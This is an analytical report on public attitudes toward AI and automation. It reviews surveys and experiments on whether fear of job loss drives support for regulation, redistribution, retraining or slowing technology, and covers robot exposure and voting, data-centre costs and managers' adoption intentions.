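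Nearly everybody fears job losses, so that fear also does little to explain why people disagree about AI. Verasight found that concern about job losses was the most consistent result across demographic groups, yet Democrats favoured considerably stronger regulation than Republicans. Something else must explain that difference. The shared fear may still be one reason why opposition is high in both parties.

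Some people fear for both their own jobs and other people's. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. His job would rank as fairly safe on a measure of exposure to language models. A survey would need questions about both his own job and other people's to find out which fear mattered more to him, and he might not know himself.

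### What threatened workers want instead

People who feel threatened by AI may prefer compensation to restriction. In a representative survey of Britain, Green and colleagues found that workers who expected to lose from AI supported redistribution about as much as those who expected to gain, although self-interest would suggest a difference. The two groups differed on immigration and on spending on education and training. Occupational exposure scores could not explain these patterns, so personal expectations seem to be linked to political views in ways the scores don't capture.

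Concern for others can also lead people to support welfare rather than oppose AI. In the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, British adults who tried generative AI became less supportive of government limits on it but more supportive of progressive social policy, although they felt no more at risk themselves. Haslberger and colleagues think the participants expected AI to benefit them and harm others. Political scientists call such views *sociotropic*, meaning based on what happens to society rather than to oneself.

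Compensation may not satisfy every worker. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income, as a share of their current salary, would persuade them to quit their job. About three quarters would leave for their full salary or less, but 20 percent refused even 120 percent. These workers have a reason to want AI kept out of their jobs that welfare payments would not remove. Workers who thought AI more likely to take their job would leave for less, and the income they required was 2 to 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of perceived threat. They may have been accepting a loss they expected, though Jacobs warns that general pessimism could explain both answers.

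Fear for jobs can also turn into anger at politics. Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about its effect on politics and, in Britain, more inclined to think the system was rigged. The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for pay. But people can think the system is rigged without wanting to slow AI, and those who already distrust politicians may expect the worst from AI too.

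### Robots and votes

Political scientists had studied automation for years before language models arrived, mostly by asking what people at risk wanted from the welfare state. Thewissen and Rueda (2019) measured risk by how routine a person's occupation was, and found that Europeans in more routine jobs supported redistribution more. According to Haslberger and colleagues' review, Kurer and Häusermann (2022) and Gallego and co-authors (2022) also considered how at risk people felt, and found that perceived and objective risk were related to policy views in similar ways.

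That agreement was not universal. Sacchi and colleagues found that routine work predicted support for compensation such as unemployment benefits, but people's own sense of risk did not. Kurer and Häusermann found that people at risk favoured compensation but were no keener than others on retraining, which economists usually recommend. None of these findings is direct evidence that people want to stop automation, since a worker who wants higher unemployment benefits may still be willing to accept it.

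Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) examined elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. Robots might already have pushed some people out of their old occupations, so they estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before the robots came, rather than using current ones. They measured exposure by combining these estimates with how automatable the occupations were and how fast the country was adopting robots.

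Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) measured exposure to robots in local labour markets in the United States, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done, and found greater support for Donald Trump in 2016 where exposure was higher. By their calculation, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not risen in the years before the election. Because they compared places, they could not show that robots had affected the work of the people who switched to Trump.

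Both studies relate robots to votes, but neither measures what voters thought about robots. Haslberger and colleagues describe research in which people blame trade and immigration for harm done by technology, and Trump campaigned on both issues. If this happened, automation changed elections without creating much opposition to automation. The pattern may not repeat with AI, because exposed workers in Western Europe now lean away from the populist right.

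### Bills, privacy and control

Some opposition has nothing to do with jobs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. Higher bills don't change how many jobs a data centre threatens, so fear for jobs can't explain this fall in support.

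In the same poll, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. But job losses came first in Anthropic's Public Record survey. Such rankings depend heavily on the options pollsters list, and electricity bills are an obvious worry in a survey on data centres.

People who fear for jobs don't necessarily want the government to regulate AI for that reason. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that over 70 percent of respondents in the Public Record survey supported regulation, and that their priorities were privacy, child safety and making companies liable for harm. They may care more about these problems than about jobs, or they may find it easier to imagine a law against misusing personal data than one that saves a bookkeeper's job.

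Distrust of AI companies could also explain opposition to AI. In one survey, 15 percent of respondents trusted these companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43 percent for independent experts. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology firms did not predict support for regulation among people who were alike in other respects, including how risky they thought AI was. Distrust may therefore increase support for regulation by making AI seem riskier, or it may be so common that it doesn't distinguish supporters of regulation from everyone else.

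Fear of losing control of AI is about as widespread as concern for workers. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, roughly the same share as wanted it to protect workers. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that majorities of Americans also expect AI to put their personal information at risk. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll in 15 countries in which job losses, loss of human control and misuse were all among the most common fears.

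Surveys often make these reasons impossible to separate. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, combined eight concerns into one scale, including a threat to one's job, a cancer recommendation from a robot and scam calls made with AI. Concern was related to experience with chatbots, trust in science and a preference for caution over unrestricted innovation, which suggests that general attitudes to science and risk matter. They measured support for further AI development separately, so comparing it with answers to the job question alone could show how closely it is related to fear for one's job.

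Fear for jobs may be hidden among the complaints about data centres. A voter afraid of losing her job to AI had no measure about that on her ballot in November, but she may have had one about a data centre. Water and electricity are also better arguments to bring to a county meeting than a job that a distant company might cut some day. Campaigners' stated reasons can't establish how many people voted against data centres because they feared for jobs. Interviews asking voters about their bills, their own job and jobs in general, and then how they voted, would give a much better estimate.

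## Do people change their views when told that jobs are at risk?

Warnings about jobs in general have mostly had little effect on what people want from government, but information about a person's own occupation has had larger effects.

Only an experiment can show whether a warning about jobs changes people's views, because fear of automation and opposition to AI can be correlated without the fear causing the opposition. People who already dislike AI may say that it threatens their job because they dislike it. A third factor can also explain both a person's fear and their views. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, give the example of workers who adapt slowly, who have more reason both to fear automation and to want a generous welfare state. If researchers choose at random who reads a warning, any later difference between readers and non-readers comes from the warning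 or from chance.

### Warnings about jobs in general

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. Earlier dates did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three warnings combined modestly raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy views.

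Oddly, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. In *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025), Menon and Zhang suggest that people found a distant date more credible. They may be right, but with only about 610 people in each group, one significant result out of three could easily be chance.

Before language models became popular, Zhang found much the same in three American experiments that told people about job losses from automation (*No Rage Against the Machines*, 2022). The information convinced people that automation threatens American jobs, but it did not change their views on redistribution, immigration or trade. Axios reported in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) that it did not increase support for retraining either.

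Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, tested whether the cause of job losses affects people's views. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a news-style article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. Some versions said that machines would replace the workers, while the control version gave no reason. Reading about the machines made no difference to average support for retraining, financial help, taxes on firms or regulation of firms. Those who read about them were more likely to think the company was justified. They also worried more about American jobs, but not about their own occupation. Because everyone read about layoffs, the experiment can't show how job losses themselves affect people's views.

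Battiston and colleagues found the clearest effect of a general warning in their 2024 three-country survey. Before asking about policy, they showed some respondents, chosen at random, a statement by a fictitious politician. A statement predicting fewer jobs and worse working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64 percent. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. Neither changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job, so personal fear of job loss can't explain the effect.

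The effect may not have come from societal threat either, because the pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, and readers may have liked that promise. When respondents chose specific policies, every statement, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views.

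### Information about one's own job

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, told a random part of a representative German sample how automatable their occupation was. On average, people had underestimated this, especially in the most automatable occupations. The information made them more concerned about their professional future and raised willingness to take further training by 5 percentage points in highly automatable occupations. The main results are about expectations and training, so they don't show whether respondents would want the technology restricted.

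Golin and Rauh ran a similar experiment with 4,284 American workers. They first asked how likely each person thought it was that automation, robots or AI would cost them their job within ten years, and the average answer was 35 percent. They then showed a randomly chosen group the average answer that workers in their own occupation had given to the same question in 2020. This figure measured what workers expected rather than what machines could do. It was bad news for some workers and good news for others.

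Workers whose figure was 50 to 100 points above their own estimate wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher and a basic income roughly twice as large. Bad news made workers more likely to say they would join a union and more supportive of government-funded retraining, but no more inclined to retrain themselves. The German workers may have reacted differently because they learned something about their tasks, while the Americans learned only what their peers feared.

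The tax result gives some idea of how much of a correlation is causal. Among workers who received no information, those with no fear of automation wanted an average tax rate below 15 percent, and those certain of losing their job wanted about 33 percent. That is a difference of at least 18 points across the whole scale of fear. If a surprise of 75 points had raised fear by 75 points, the correlation would predict a rise in the preferred tax rate of

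0.75 × 18 = 13.5 points

The actual rise was 4 points. If people fully believed the figure, this would mean that most of the correlation has other causes. But people rarely accept a surprising figure completely, and if they raised their own estimate by only 22 points, the correlation would predict the 4-point rise that Golin and Rauh found. So the experiment shows that fear has some effect on views about taxes, but the size of that effect depends on how far people believed the figure.

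### Compensation or restriction?

Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, asked Spaniards about compensating workers and slowing technology. A randomly chosen group, who first answered three neutral questions about new technology at work, were more supportive than other respondents of government action to slow workplace technology, but not of higher unemployment benefits or more social services.

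The effect was concentrated among people likely to be pessimistic about technology. Gallego and colleagues had to predict who these people were from age, income, politics and other characteristics, because asking everyone about their fears would have given the control group the same reminder. The three questions contained no bad news, so they probably didn't create new fears. Instead, people who already had such fears became more inclined to slow the technology down when they thought about them. This is useful evidence of a causal link, though pessimism itself was not randomly assigned.

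*What If You See It?*, a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and co-authors, dealt with more current technology. It showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) argues from an American experiment that people who like technology respond to its threat to jobs by supporting measures against foreigners rather than technology. According to Ladreit's summary of Wu's work, however, the threat had no average effect on support for limiting trade and immigration, because reactions differed by party, and it increased demand to restrict companies' use of new technology. Ladreit's own results also conflict with Wu's argument. In the control group, people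 who said robots or foreign competition had already displaced them were more nationalist than others, but this difference did not appear among people whose article named machines as the cause.

The table compares the experiments that asked about workers' own jobs or jobs in general. A dash means the outcome was not among the main results.

| Experiment | Jobs in the message | Welfare, taxes or training | Restricting technology |
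|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | In general | No change | No change |
| Zhang | In general | No change | – |
| Ladreit | At one company | No change | No change in support for regulating firms |
| Battiston and colleagues | In general | Slight rise after any statement | More support for a robot tax after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one |
| Lergetporer and colleagues | Own occupation | More willingness to train | – |
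| Golin and Rauh | Own occupation | Higher taxes and basic income | – |
| Gallego and colleagues | Own workplace | No change | More support for slowing it |
| Anelli and co-authors | Own main task | No change in redistribution | Affected support |

All four messages about people's own work had some effect, while three of the four about other people's jobs changed no policy views. But the messages also differed in other ways. A video of a machine doing the viewer's own work is more vivid than a paragraph about experts' forecasts, and might have more effect even if it showed somebody else's job. A better test would randomly give some people a figure for their own occupation and others a figure for all jobs, in the same format.

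The two experiments that gave people a message about their own work and then asked about both restriction and redistribution found an effect on support for restriction but none on support for redistribution. Workers in Golin and Rauh's study did want more redistribution, but the questions about taxes and benefits did not offer restriction as an alternative.

### Managers who saw a video about job losses

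Managers can keep AI out of a workplace without any law. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain on 24 and 25 November 2025. Most viewed AI favourably, and only 13 percent expected it mainly to displace labour. A randomly selected group watched a two-minute video about evidence that AI displaces workers, while a control group watched one with neutral facts about AI companies.

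The video on job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. A third video, about productivity gains, had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already believed in those gains.

This is a large effect for a short video, but a wish to protect workers can't fully explain it, because the managers also planned to hire or keep slightly fewer staff. Merritt and colleagues think the video made the managers want to leave things as they were. The managers also answered immediately after the video, and their answers had no consequences for them. A manager whose chief executive is pushing for rapid adoption of AI may soon forget the video.

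### What a null result can mean

When a warning has no effect on policy views, the fear it was supposed to raise may not matter, or the warning may not have raised it enough. The effect is roughly

change in policy support = change in fear × effect of fear on policy support

The null results from Menon and Zhang's and Ladreit's experiments rule out large effects but not small ones. In Gallego and colleagues' Spanish data, support for slowing workplace technology was 28 percentage points higher among the most concerned people than among the least concerned. If this whole difference were causal and a warning raised fear by 5 percent of the scale, support would rise by only 1.4 points. With 610 people in each group, as in Menon and Zhang's experiment, the margin of error for a yes-or-no question is about 5.6 points, so an effect that small would almost certainly go undetected. Ladreit designed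 her experiment to detect effects of 0.13 standard deviations, which is about 6.5 points on an evenly split question.

People may also already believe the warnings. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The pessimistic statement mostly raised concern about job losses among people who had been optimistic beforehand, as one would expect if the others already agreed with it.

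Inattention also seems to weaken the effects. The effects Battiston and colleagues found were about twice as large among respondents who made fewer than three mistakes in questions about the statement they had read. Careful readers may differ from other people, though, so this doesn't prove that everyone would react as strongly if they paid attention.

People may also disbelieve the warning, sometimes reasonably. Americans who doubted in March 2024 that AI would be replacing workers across most professions by 2026 were right about the jobs, since the available data show no such losses.

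An average effect of zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The findings were reassuring and reduced concern on average, but they shifted people's policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had previously believed about the future of work.

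The best evidence that fear does not affect a policy view would be an experiment that greatly increases fear and leaves the view unchanged. Ladreit's experiment doesn't provide this for personal threat, because readers felt no more at risk themselves. Zhang's comes closer for societal threat, since people came to see automation as a danger to American jobs without wanting more redistribution. That result gives little indication of whether they wanted automation slowed.

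### Would a warning work better now?

All these experiments ran before AI agents improved around the turn of 2026. Ladreit's article was about machines in a food factory, and even the managers' survey ended by the end of November 2025. People who dismissed a warning in 2024 may find it more believable if they have since watched an agent complete a day's work. A repeat of Anelli and co-authors' experiment could now show a model doing a whole project instead of a single task.

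A general warning could also have less effect now, because more people already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Battiston and colleagues found that party leaders hardly mentioned AI, so respondents had few cues about which side their party was on. Since then, some Americans have voted on data centres, and they may judge a politician's warning by the politician's party. The older studies are therefore a poor guide to how large the effects would be in 2026, although the difference between hearing about one's own job and hearing about everyone's may well persist.

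The same experiments suggest that Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure probably did little by itself to turn people against automation. It describes jobs in general, and a single news story about it would have only a weak effect. Its Oxford origin may not have made it much more persuasive. Golin and Rauh told some workers that the figure in their experiment came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs. Attributing it to people in similar jobs had, if anything, slightly more effect on views about redistribution.

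The scores for single occupations had more potential to change people's views. A bookkeeper who put her risk at 35 percent and then read the figure of 0.98 would see a gap of 63 points, large enough to put her in the group whose preferred tax rate rose by 4 points. But this would happen only if she looked up her occupation and misread a score for technical feasibility as her chance of losing her job. These experiments also can't show whether hearing such figures in headlines for more than a decade had an effect that reading one paragraph in a survey does not.
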